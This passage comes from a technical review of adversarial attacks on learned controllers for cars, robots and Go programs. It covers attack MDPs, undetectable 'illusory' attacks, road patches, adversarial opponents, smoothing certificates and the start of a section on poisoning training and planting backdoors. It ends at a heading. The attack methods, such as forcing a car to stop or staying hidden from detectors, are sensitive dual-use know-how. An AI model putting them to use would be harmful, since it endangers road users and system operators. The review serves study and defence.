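The bound is very loose in this example. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, α is 182. The vehicle always brakes on one reading and always drives on the other, so D is 1 and the bound limits the loss to 182, even though the vehicle can lose at most 10. The bound would guarantee a loss below 1 only if D were under about half a per cent, which would mean the vehicle did nearly the same thing whether or not the sensor reported an obstacle.

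Better mathematics could tighten the bound but not remove the difficulty. If the attacker can swap "near" and "far" at will, the reading carries no reliable information, and a policy that depends on it alone cannot tell the two apart. The guarantee is useful only when B(s) is small, for example when an attacker can shift a measured distance by a few centimetres at most and most obstacles are metres from the braking threshold.

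### A car made of several learned parts

Most vehicles don't have one network that turns one reading into one action. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) applies the same idea to machines that combine several learned components and switch between modes of operation. Its example is a simplified self-driving car with six modes: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. Each mode relies on different models and sensors, such as a kerb detector for parking and a lane detector for lane keeping.

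The attacker wants the car to stop as soon as possible. They know the diagram of modes but have only limited knowledge of the networks. In mode s they try to trick the car into action a, and succeed with probability q(s, a). If they fail, the car does what it would have done anyway, which is action b with probability P(b | s). The chance of ending up in mode s′ is then

q(s, a) · [a leads to s′] + (1 − q(s, a)) · Σ_b P(b | s) · [b leads to s′],

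where a square bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Add a reward of 1 for the stopped mode, 0 for every other and a discount factor to favour speed, and this is once more an MDP. With six modes, a computer can solve it exactly.

The solution tells the attacker what to attempt in every mode, and the best attempt in one mode can depend on weaknesses in another. Suppose the attacker can push a lane-keeping car into decelerating or into parking equally easily. From decelerating they can force a stop 60% of the time, from parking only 30%. With everything else equal, they should give the car a reason to slow down. Now the manufacturer protects the engine data used while decelerating, and the 60% falls to 10%. The best attack on a lane-keeping car switches to parking, although nobody has touched any component used for lane keeping. (One sentence in the preprint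 has this preference the wrong way round, but its equation gives the result described here.)

A car's ordinary driving style also affects how hard it is to attack. If the car tends to brake for hazards, one phantom obstacle in the camera image may be enough to stop it. A car tuned to keep moving will drive around the phantom, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. Testing the camera network alone would miss this difference, because the network is fooled equally often in both cars.

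Choi and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, and its probabilities are illustrative rather than measured on a real car. The model assumes that a failed attack leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, but a failed attempt to slow the car might make it swerve. The model also gives each mode a fixed success rate, regardless of what is in the camera's view. The method could help a manufacturer decide which component to protect first, but only after someone has measured how often each one can be fooled.

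### Why defending is harder

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jeremy McMahan and three colleagues, extends the attacker's MDP to all four points of access within a control step: states, observations, actions and rewards. The paper splits each step into four smaller ones, so that the attacker makes one choice at a time and remembers what has already happened within the step. Each quarter-step has a discount factor of γ^(1/4), so the discount over the whole step is still γ. An attacker can then compute the best combined attack in *polynomial time*, meaning that the amount of computation grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

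The defender has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will study it and respond as harmfully as possible. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately best policy is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is true even if the attack is fixed and known, because the defender can't see the true state and has to act on unreliable evidence.

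The defender's task is tractable too when the attacker cannot falsify observations and the policy always knows the true state. McMahan and colleagues can then compute the best defence in polynomial time, even against an attacker who changes the motor commands. They work backwards from the final step. At each step, they work out how the attacker would respond to every possible action, then choose the action with the least bad outcome.

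The demonstration uses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. An agent has twenty steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 for each step in lava. Without an attack, it scores 3. An attacker who can interfere only in two unguarded areas at the edges can lower the score to −100 with false observations and −160 with altered actions. With the computed defence, the agent takes a route between the two areas and scores 3 again. The example favours the defender, who knows where the attacks will happen and has a safe route no longer than the dangerous one.

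The two results establish that attacker and defender face different kinds of problem, and that the difference arises from observations, but neither result translates directly into hours of computing. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and the number of possible greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 17,000 digits. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a particular robot may be easier to defend.

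Memory helps the defender. Zhang and colleagues built a world with three states, where one action is right in the first state and a second action is right in the other two. Each right action earns 1 point, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the attacker can report any state as any other. The policy that is best without an attack has a value of 100, which falls to 0 under attack because the attacker can make every action wrong. Tossing a coin has a value of 50 in either case because it ignores the reported state. Always taking the second action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the other. No policy without memory is best from every state, so none is optimal in the usual sense.

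A policy that remembers past observations can detect some false ones. If a parked van was four metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, it can't be forty metres ahead now. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents what it describes as the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria when both the policy and the attacker can use the past. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side could do much better by changing only its own strategy. The algorithm came six years after the original model, which suggests that the full problem is hard.

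### Guarantees from added noise

Because finding the best defence is infeasible, researchers have looked for policies with a guaranteed minimum performance. *Randomised smoothing*, the most general method, adds random noise to each observation before the policy uses it.

Noisy versions of the true observation form a cloud around it, and noisy versions of the attacker's false observation form another. If the attacker's change is small compared with the spread of the noise, σ, the two clouds overlap almost completely, so the policy must take any given action nearly as often across one cloud as across the other. This argument works for any network, however complicated.

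Size here means ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the observation, rather than the per-number limit ‖δ‖∞.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing to certify single actions. Their method applies to policies that choose actions by their Q(s, a) estimates, as the Atari programs did. It averages these estimates over the noise and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If q₁ is the rescaled value of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, the choice can't change as long as ‖δ‖₂ is at most

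r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Take a single distance reading with noise of ten centimetres, and values of 0.8 for braking and 0.5 for driving on. Then r is about four centimetres, so a smaller shift can't stop the vehicle from braking. More noise increases σ but also blurs the difference between the two actions, so the designer has to find a middle value. The averages come from random samples, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence instead of absolute certainty.

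An unchanged action is more than a defender always needs. In the video game Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is flying away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the outcome of a whole run. The attacker has one budget B for all the changes together, with √(Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂²) ≤ B, and may save it for the moments that matter. If the smoothed policy reaches a given score with probability at least p when left alone, then under any such attack it does so with probability at least

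Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B / σ).

A policy that succeeds 99% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 91% of the time if B equals σ, 63% if B is twice σ, and 25% if B is three times σ.

The proof is hard because the attacker can watch how the policy reacted to earlier noise and adjust later changes. The distributions of noisy observations with and without an attack can therefore differ in shape as well as position. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for the purposes of the bound, no adaptive attacker does better than one who uses the entire attack budget to change a single number in the first observation. They also constructed a case in which the loss is as large as the bound allows, so tightening the bound requires more assumptions about the task. For a one-point version of Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed score was higher than the score undefended policies achieved under attack.

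The longer a run lasts, the smaller the changes the guarantee covers at each step. If an attacker changes T observations equally, it covers a change of up to B / √T in each. A walking robot makes 3,000 decisions a minute, so if B equals σ, the guarantee for a one-minute run covers changes of less than 2% of the noise's spread at each step. For an hour-long run, it covers about 0.25%. Kumar and colleagues had this problem with Pong, where their guarantees did not scale to a full game.

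CROP can also certify the return by following every sequence of actions that an attack could cause and reporting the worst result. This requires the same action to always have the same effect, which rules out traffic. In Pong, it could certify a score above zero only for a narrow range of small changes. Later work has tried to certify more. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average return directly by optimisation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) considers policies judged by more than their average return, which suits machines whose rare failures matter most.

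The noise added by smoothing also makes a policy perform worse. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing reduced the success rate of several route-finding policies to about 65% with no attacker present. Its solution was to deploy the policies without smoothing and treat the certificate as a check on the training. The deployed policies therefore have no guarantee, because the certificate applies only to the smoothed versions, though the approach may still be sensible engineering.

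### Attacks that no detector can find

If a policy can't withstand an attack, perhaps it can at least notice one and stop. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out when this is impossible. They compare the probability of each sequence of observations and actions with and without the attacker. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average over normal sequences of

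log (probability without attack / probability with attack).

If it is zero, the two situations produce identical statistics, and no detector that uses only this data can do better than guessing. Such an attack is called a perfect illusory attack.

In their smallest example, a world starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The victim must pick the action that matches the state, and its expected return without an attack is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but also swaps the frequencies of the two readings, which anyone counting them would notice. An attacker can avoid this by always lying about the rarer state and lying half the time about the more common one. The readings then appear in their usual proportions, and the victim's expected return falls to 1/6.

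The same trick works on the vehicle with the hidden obstacles. The attacker reports "far" for every near obstacle, and "near" in a random quarter of the steps when the road is clear. The road is clear in 80% of steps, so the vehicle reads "near" in 20% of all steps, exactly as often as without the attack and in an equally random order. It brakes when the road is clear and drives into real obstacles. Its value is 3.57, as low as under the clumsy attack, and nothing in the readings reveals the attack before the crash.

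Real sensor data is less random than this because obstacles don't appear and vanish between steps, and that helps the defender. To handle such cases, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attacks to do as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence below a threshold. In four simulated control tasks, a detector set to a 3% false alarm rate caught older attacks almost always but the new ones very rarely. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks also couldn't reliably tell the new attacks from normal runs, though a sample that small would have revealed only a large difference.

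These attackers know how the world behaves, see the true state, remember everything the victim has received, and control all of it. A bumper switch or a second camera that they can't reach would break the illusion. If the attack is imperfect, an operator who pools records from a thousand vehicles has a thousand times as much evidence as one vehicle provides, assuming the attacker treats them all alike. The authors conclude that software alone may not be enough and recommend protecting the sensors and their connections.

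### What the proofs assume

A guarantee about return holds only in the environment where the return was measured. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each estimate. At one minute per run, a robot would need about a week for each estimate, so in practice the runs will come from a simulator, and the guarantee will hold only in that simulator.

The most important assumption is that an attack is a small step in a mathematical space. Zhang and colleagues say B(s) is usually a set of "neighbouring" states, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. This suits a slightly wrong GPS reading but not a sticker. In an 84-by-84 picture with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one level out of 255 gives a change of length 0.33. Turning a ten-by-ten patch from black to white affects only 1.4% of the picture but gives a change of length 10, thirty times as much. To keep B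 equal to σ for that one frame, the noise would need a standard deviation ten times the full range from black to white, which would make the camera practically useless.

Designers also can't simply demand a bigger radius, because the measure does not distinguish a harmless flicker from something the car must react to. A distant pedestrian might cover ten pixels and be a tenth darker than the road behind them, which changes the picture by a length of 0.32. A policy guaranteed to act the same way for every change up to 0.33 would therefore ignore the pedestrian.

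The model also overstates what an attacker can do with a sticker. It lets the attacker choose a new false observation at every step, whereas a pattern taped to a lamp post stays the same.

The attacker's MDP works for any set B(s), whatever its size or shape. It can also model a fixed poster if the poster is added to the state and the attacker chooses it once at the start. Smoothing doesn't give a useful guarantee against a poster, because its proof depends on the overlap between the noise distributions around the original and altered observations, and a poster changes the observation so much that almost no overlap remains.

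## Simulator experiments on trained controllers

Because a proof that a worst attack exists may not show how much damage it would do to a particular walking robot or driving policy, researchers measure the damage by training a policy in a simulator, freezing it and attacking it many times. As a control, they can replace the computed attack with random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much harm, the policy is fragile, and ordinary disturbances such as dirt on the lens may be a bigger concern than an attacker. If the noise does almost nothing, the weakness will rarely appear unless someone looks for it.

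### False observations

Sandy Huang and four colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2017, attacking policies that played Atari games. They altered every frame by the method used on the panda, to make the policy's preferred action less likely. As Mohan, Kriegl and Schön recount in *RoAd-RL* (2026), small changes lowered the scores of policies trained with three different algorithms. The perturbations often also worked against another network that had learned the same game.

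In the same year, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to alter every frame. Many moves in Pong hardly matter. They estimated how critical a moment was by measuring how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst. Attacking only the critical frames, about a quarter of the total, did as much damage as attacking every frame. They also tried to steer the agent into a state chosen by the attacker. To do this, they predicted future frames, planned a route to that state and altered the images so that the agent followed it.

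Both methods compute the false image frame by frame. The learned adversary that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 did much more damage than earlier attacks on simulated robots that observe joint angles and speeds instead of images. The two large benchmarks of 2026 use gradient attacks, so a policy that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who plans ahead.

*RoAd-RL* covers two small tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. The lander's observation is eight numbers, such as its height and tilt, and the car's is 25 describing the traffic around it. The attacker knows the policy's weights and has a budget of at most 0.05. For each policy, Mohan and colleagues averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without an attack, so a score of 1 means the attacks did no harm on average.

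The attacks degraded both lander policies. A policy of the type used for Atari games scored 0.79 under a single-step attack, and a policy that sets the engines continuously, trained with the SAC algorithm, scored 0.59 under a ten-step attack. The SAC result is worse than it looks because the benchmark measures the two attack budgets differently. The attacker may change each of the eight observed numbers by up to ε for the first policy, but ε limits the length of the whole change for the SAC policy, so the longest change allowed is almost three times shorter.

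The attacks had almost no effect in the motorway tests, where scores were between 0.97 and 1.00. One driving policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. It looks like this policy does the same thing whatever it observes, rather than being robust. One lander improved under attack because it was so poor that a disturbance sometimes helped, which Mohan and colleagues point out is not robustness either. They did not try random noise as an attack, so their results don't show whether the landers are especially vulnerable to attacks or just sensitive to any bad readings.

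Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *ARB4WM*. They attacked four versions of Dreamer, an agent that compresses each camera picture into a short list of numbers, keeps a running memory of them, learns to predict what will follow, and trains on its own predictions. Momenta's R7 uses the same broad idea on a much larger scale. The agents performed twenty simulated tasks, half with a robot arm, such as closing a window, and half such as walking or balancing a pole. The attacker knows all the agent's weights and may change each pixel by up to ε.

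An agent with so many parts gives the attacker a choice of targets. The benchmark tries five:

- push the action away from the normal one;
- make the policy undecided between actions;
- lower the agent's estimate of V(s), the return it expects;
- shift its internal memory;
- make its prediction of the next state disagree with the new picture.

Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the policy undecided did the most in 28. Attacking the value estimate can ruin a robot arm's movements because the agent computes the estimate and the action from the same internal numbers, and an image that distorts one will usually distort the other.

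The benchmark's main score is again an average over budgets, where 1 is a perfect result. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.82 on the walking and balancing tasks under random noise, and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. With the robot arm, it scored 0.87 under noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under attack. Deliberate attacks therefore did more damage here than random noise. The weakest agent, Dreamer-Pro, completed 97% of the arm tasks undisturbed but fell to about 0.6 under noise alone, so a dirty lens could be a serious problem for it.

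*ARB4WM* also varied the timing on four of the tasks. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores under random noise and under the attack on its value estimate.

| Frames altered | Random noise | Attack on the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| First half of the run | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the run | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 |
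| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Three clean frames out of four are enough to undo most of the harm. Feedback helps here because accurate frames correct the agent's memory before the error grows. This is consistent with Lin's result, because an attacker who strikes at fixed intervals will miss most of the critical moments.

Early attacks did more damage than late ones. *ARB4WM* attributes this to the memory, which carries false information forward after the attack has stopped. That is plausible, but a walker with no memory would also lose more from an early fall because more of the run would remain, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

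In another test, where an arm reaches for a target, the attacker computed perturbations on one Dreamer agent and used them on the other three. The victims lost between 55% and 77% of the maximum score, averaged over attack budgets. An attack could therefore work without access to the victim's weights, although these four agents were closely related and had the same tasks and training budget. A company's private policy would probably be harder to imitate.

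### Corrupted commands

An attacker can also change the commands sent to the motors without altering the observations. In 2020, Xian Yeow Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander and two-legged walker. Their attacker knew the policy and had a limited budget of changes to divide among the motors and over time. Planning the changes several steps ahead did much more damage than choosing them one step at a time with the same budget.

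Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, gave their attacker less to work with. The attacker can't see inside the policy, and picks one number δᵢ for each joint, which stays the same for the whole walk. If the policy orders a torque aᵢ, the joint delivers

(1 + δᵢ) aᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.3, a joint can be up to 30% too strong or too weak. To find the most harmful combination of joint errors, the program simulates a hundred walks with each candidate and compares the average rewards. *Differential evolution* speeds up the search by maintaining a population of candidates, making new ones by adding the difference between two of them to the best so far, and keeping whichever do more harm.

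The search succeeded against Ant, a four-legged simulated robot with eight joints. Its reward dropped sharply from ε = 0.3 upwards, and at ε = 0.5 it tended to fall over. The worst combination disturbed three legs and largely spared the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. Many candidate combinations mainly disturbed the leg that did most of the work in walking, making it push too hard against the ground. Differential evolution found a more harmful combination than random search did in the same computing time, although random search is a demanding baseline because it selects the worst of many random combinations.

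Humanoid, a two-legged robot with seventeen joints, was unaffected even at ε = 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it had fallen so often in training that it had learned to recover, or that a robot with fewer feet on the ground passes on less of the disturbance. The scoring may also hide some of the attack's effect. Humanoid earns five points for each time step it stays up (Ant earns one) plus three times its forward speed, so a robot that staggered along slowly could keep much of its reward.

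This would be an odd attack, because an intruder who can rescale the torques could presumably switch them off. Otomo and colleagues are more interested in worn or badly modelled motors, whose errors also tend to stay constant for a whole walk. Their search is a way to find the joint where a fault would do the most harm. Other researchers have since looked for weaknesses in a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, with a similar aim.

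### Opponents with odd movements

An attacker with no access to a machine's electronics can still try to disrupt it by moving about in front of it. Gleave and colleagues tested this attack in simulated games, where their learned adversaries won contests by lying on the ground. In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid has to run past another to a finishing line. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by *self-play*, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversary trained for only 20 million steps, playing against the frozen victim without seeing its weights.

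The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up, but it won 86% of the games. An ordinary blocker, which stands up and tries to get in the runner's way, won 47%. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner and fed it a fixed, typical position instead.

| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
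| Learned adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot observe its opponent is worse at dodging a real blocker, but it runs past an adversary lying in a heap on the floor. The adversary therefore wins because observing its body misleads the runner, and hardly at all by physically blocking the way.

Random behaviour is the equivalent of noise here. An opponent that twitched at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the games in *You Shall Not Pass*, so an adversary that wins by lying down must do so in the right position. But in a penalty shootout between two humanoids, random and limp goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success in that game can be explained without a learned strategy.

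The method also has limits. In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than an ordinary opponent. It also did worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues think fewer joints give the adversary fewer ways to produce a strange observation.

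These victims received the exact position of every joint in the opponent's body. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from a camera, and an attack that depends on the precise angle of an elbow may not work when the angle is only estimated. The victims' training may also have contributed to their vulnerability, because a runner that had only met blockers using ordinary tactics would have had little training in responding to anything else. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave describes retraining a victim against its adversary and then repeating the attack. The new adversary tripped the runner, which is a more recognisable way to block an opponent.

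### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoids may have failed because they were not very good, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a program far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The rules of Go also tightly limit what an attacker can do.

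The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained a new network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The attackers began with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

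The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then patched this fault by hand and attacked again. The second adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring when KataGo failed to protect it. This attack won over 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had not played in training.

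The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it has found one weakness in KataGo, a very strong player. Human experts have learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer. Finding it took up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly 2,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor. The result suggests that training an agent to a high level of skill is unlikely to make it robust.

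KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo of December 2023 never lost to the original adversary, but after some further training the adversary won up to 92% of its games with a slight variation on its original attack. The developer then added more of these positions to the training. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

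The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The final victim beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final victim, provided the victim did not search too deeply. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. It also lost to ring attacks, so the original network design cannot be the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself can share a blind spot with every opponent.

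*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two network designs and reports that this cut a ring adversary's success rate well below its previous level of about 70%. But that adversary was made for earlier programs. The retrained KataGo had also passed this kind of test, then failed against an attacker that was allowed to adapt.

A car's controller should be easier to fool than KataGo because it has no time to examine thousands of continuations before each turn of the wheel. But the Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against a perfect copy of the victim. Someone looking for the equivalent of the ring in a production car needs either the car's software or a very good imitation of it.

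### Bystanders

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attacks the victim through agents that have no part in its task, such as other cars on the same motorway. The attacker controls only these agents, sees only what is near them, and does not know the victim's rewards.

That leaves the adversary without an obvious reward of its own. Peng and colleagues give it one based on visible signs of failure: damage to the victim and delay to its task. They then train a network M with memory to share out the credit among the steps of a run. It learns to make

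(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

small, where R is the attacker's total for the run and oₜ is what the attacking cars observe at step t. The attacker can then estimate during the run which movements are helping.

On a simulated motorway with three victims, three attackers and two other cars, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim and three attackers, it fell from 72% to 28%. In four battles in the computer game *StarCraft II*, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to 10% or less.

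The motorway result is less alarming than it looks, because three badly driven cars among eight would cause trouble for most human drivers. A reward for damage does not distinguish between confusing a victim and driving into it, and the main comparison is with no attack rather than with three cars that move at random. Elsewhere in the paper, attackers using an older kind of reward reduced success on the motorway by only about 25%, so their presence alone does not explain the whole result. The gap between the two rewards was much smaller at the intersection, where the older one reduced success by 30% and the new one by 45%.

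### Patterns beside the road

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single fixed pattern that would guide a car to a place the attacker chose, such as off the right-hand side of the road. They attacked a policy trained by reinforcement learning to drive in CarRacing, a simple game that shows the track from above.

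The attack used a rectangular pattern of 25 by 30 pixels, fixed to the ground beside the track, so the car saw it from a changing position as it drove. To design the pattern, the attackers first trained a network to predict how the scene would change after each action. With this network and the policy's weights, they could calculate the car's path over the next 25 steps for a given pattern, and how to change each pixel to bring that path closer to the target.

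The attack made the car deviate from its path in all three situations tested. It reduced the car's reward by 18% on a straight road and by 32% in both left and right bends. Random patterns in the same place did not reduce the reward on the straight road or in the left bend, but reduced it by 11% in the right bend. Under attack, the car reached roughly the place the attackers intended, but it did not turn as far as they had planned, and on the straight road it ended up only partly off the road.

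The budget was 0.9 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, so the attackers could repaint the rectangle almost freely. That is reasonable for a poster, which doesn't have to be invisible, but the attack does seem to need a large budget. Buddareddygari and colleagues measured how far the car's actions departed from normal on the straight road. The error was 0.126 with a budget of 0.9 and 0.064 with a budget of 0.1, the same as for a random pattern that used the whole range from black to white. The attack also depended on where the pattern was placed, and it was weaker when the pattern was partly out of view.

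*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on complete driving programs in CARLA, a simulator with streets, traffic and a realistic camera view, whereas CarRacing consists of a policy and a track. The three programs came from CARLA's public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, and ran with their code unchanged. The attacker knows the weights of the network that processes the camera images but not the rest of the program, and may place a printed patch on the road.

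Of the three, only Rails learned to drive by a form of reinforcement learning, which calculated the value of possible actions from recorded drives. NEAT learned by imitating a hand-written driving program, and TCP by imitating a policy that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. The study is therefore better evidence about driving software in general than about learned controllers as defined here.

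Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. In the test with TCP, the patch stopped the car in each of three trials, all on the same stretch of road. A patch of random noise did not stop it, and neither did a patch computed without accounting for how CARLA's lighting changes colours.

Patches designed to steer the car failed at first. On a straight road, they made TCP's network aim left, but the car kept going straight. TCP compares the network's planned path with the next point on its GPS route and, if the two differ too much, steers towards the GPS point instead. Wong and colleagues checked this by replacing the network's aim with a constant left turn, and the car still kept to its lane. The attack worked only after they switched off the GPS rule. They calculated that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

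NEAT has a similar rule, and the attack still failed with that rule switched off. NEAT's steering commands come from a *PID controller*, a standard formula that sets the wheel according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The patch made the network plan a weaker right turn, but the controller still steered the car round the bend.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a stopped car is still on its route, so a rule that compares its direction with the route does not intervene. Driving software must also be ready to brake at any moment. A designer could add a check for stops without a visible cause, but it would sometimes overrule a network that had detected a real pedestrian. Stopping the car may be enough for attackers who want to block a road or cause a rear-end collision.

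The GPS rule works because the attacker can affect the camera but not the GPS receiver. It would not help against a pattern that kept the planned path within the permitted deviation from the route, and even a small deviation, such as two metres to the left, may put the car in front of a lorry.

Learned controllers can also set traffic lights. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) simulates cars that send false information to such a system to shorten their own journeys, not to cause crashes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning coordinates their reports. The colluding cars saved more time than cars that each lied for their own benefit, but this advantage shrank as more cars joined the group. The cars need no access to the traffic computer beyond the messages it already accepts. The simulation leaves out what cars might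 lose by lying and any attempt to filter the reports. A city could check the reports against vehicle counts from cameras or sensors in the road.

### What simulators leave out

In most of these experiments, the simulator pauses while the attacker computes. The stronger attack in *ARB4WM* recalculates the image ten times for every frame, and a real robot would keep moving during that time. Fixed torque errors, patterns prepared in advance, and opponents that have already learned how to move avoid this problem. Latency in the victim's system could also make some attacks more damaging, because a policy that acts on slightly old readings has less room to recover.

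Weather and light can also either weaken an attack or help it. Simulated daylight in CARLA bleached the colours of the patches, and Wong and colleagues eventually disabled the lighting effects on them, so that each patch looked lit from within. If a mild change of colour can defeat a patch, then rain, glare or a dirty lens may well do so. But rain also hides the lane markings, which may make a car easier to mislead.

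These experiments also leave out calibration errors. The simulated humanoids receive exact joint positions, and the CarRacing attackers know where their pattern will appear in the picture. On a real machine, the camera sits a few millimetres off, the printer gets the colours slightly wrong and each motor responds a little differently. These errors spoil attacks that depend on precision. Robots trained with domain randomisation have also practised coping with them. The *RoAd-RL* policies, by contrast, used the default settings of a standard software library, so their fragility may be weak evidence about commercial robots.

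The software around the policy probably matters most for driving, as the steering attacks on TCP and NEAT showed. In tests of the network alone, those attacks would have counted as successes. Apollo and Autoware, two open platforms for self-driving cars, come closer to the full software of a real vehicle. But researchers who use them have to assemble their own system and invent their own scenarios, so it is hard for others to repeat the attack on a different car.

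## Experiments that tamper with training

An attacker who can interfere with training can create a weakness and choose what triggers it, whereas the attackers who beat KataGo had to search for a weakness that already existed.

### Where training is exposed

Few teams build everything that goes into a learned controller. Teams often use another organisation's simulator, rented computers and a public library that implements the learning algorithm, and they may start from downloaded weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rarely inspect or modify such parts because even small changes to the code can ruin training. The paper also cites attacks on ordinary software that used the same routes. In one, someone published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and installers fetched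 it instead of the genuine one.

The team usually writes the reward function itself, but it may be only a few lines long, and one wrong number can change what the policy learns. Attackers can also tamper with training through vehicles already on the road. In *federated learning*, each car trains a copy of a network on its own data and shares the updated network instead of the data. In *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) expect federated learning to create new security risks. A compromised car could, for example, send an update that makes every other car perform worse.

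### Three things an attacker might want

The crudest attacks aim to stop the policy from learning. If an intruder randomly flips the sign of the rewards, a delivery robot never learns to stay on the pavement. This wastes the developers' time and money, but they are unlikely to release such a robot.

A more ambitious attacker trains the robot to follow a policy the attacker has chosen. Suppose the robot can save ten seconds, worth 5 points, by cutting across a driveway at a 1% risk of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 10 points, more than the 5 gained, so the robot learns to go around. If the attacker lowers the penalty to 400, the expected penalty is only 4 points and the robot learns to cut across. It will then cut across in every test, and a developer can discover the problem by recalculating the scores with the correct penalty.

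A backdoor is harder to discover because the policy misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Most of the experiments on robots and vehicles concern backdoors.

### Planting a trigger through rewards

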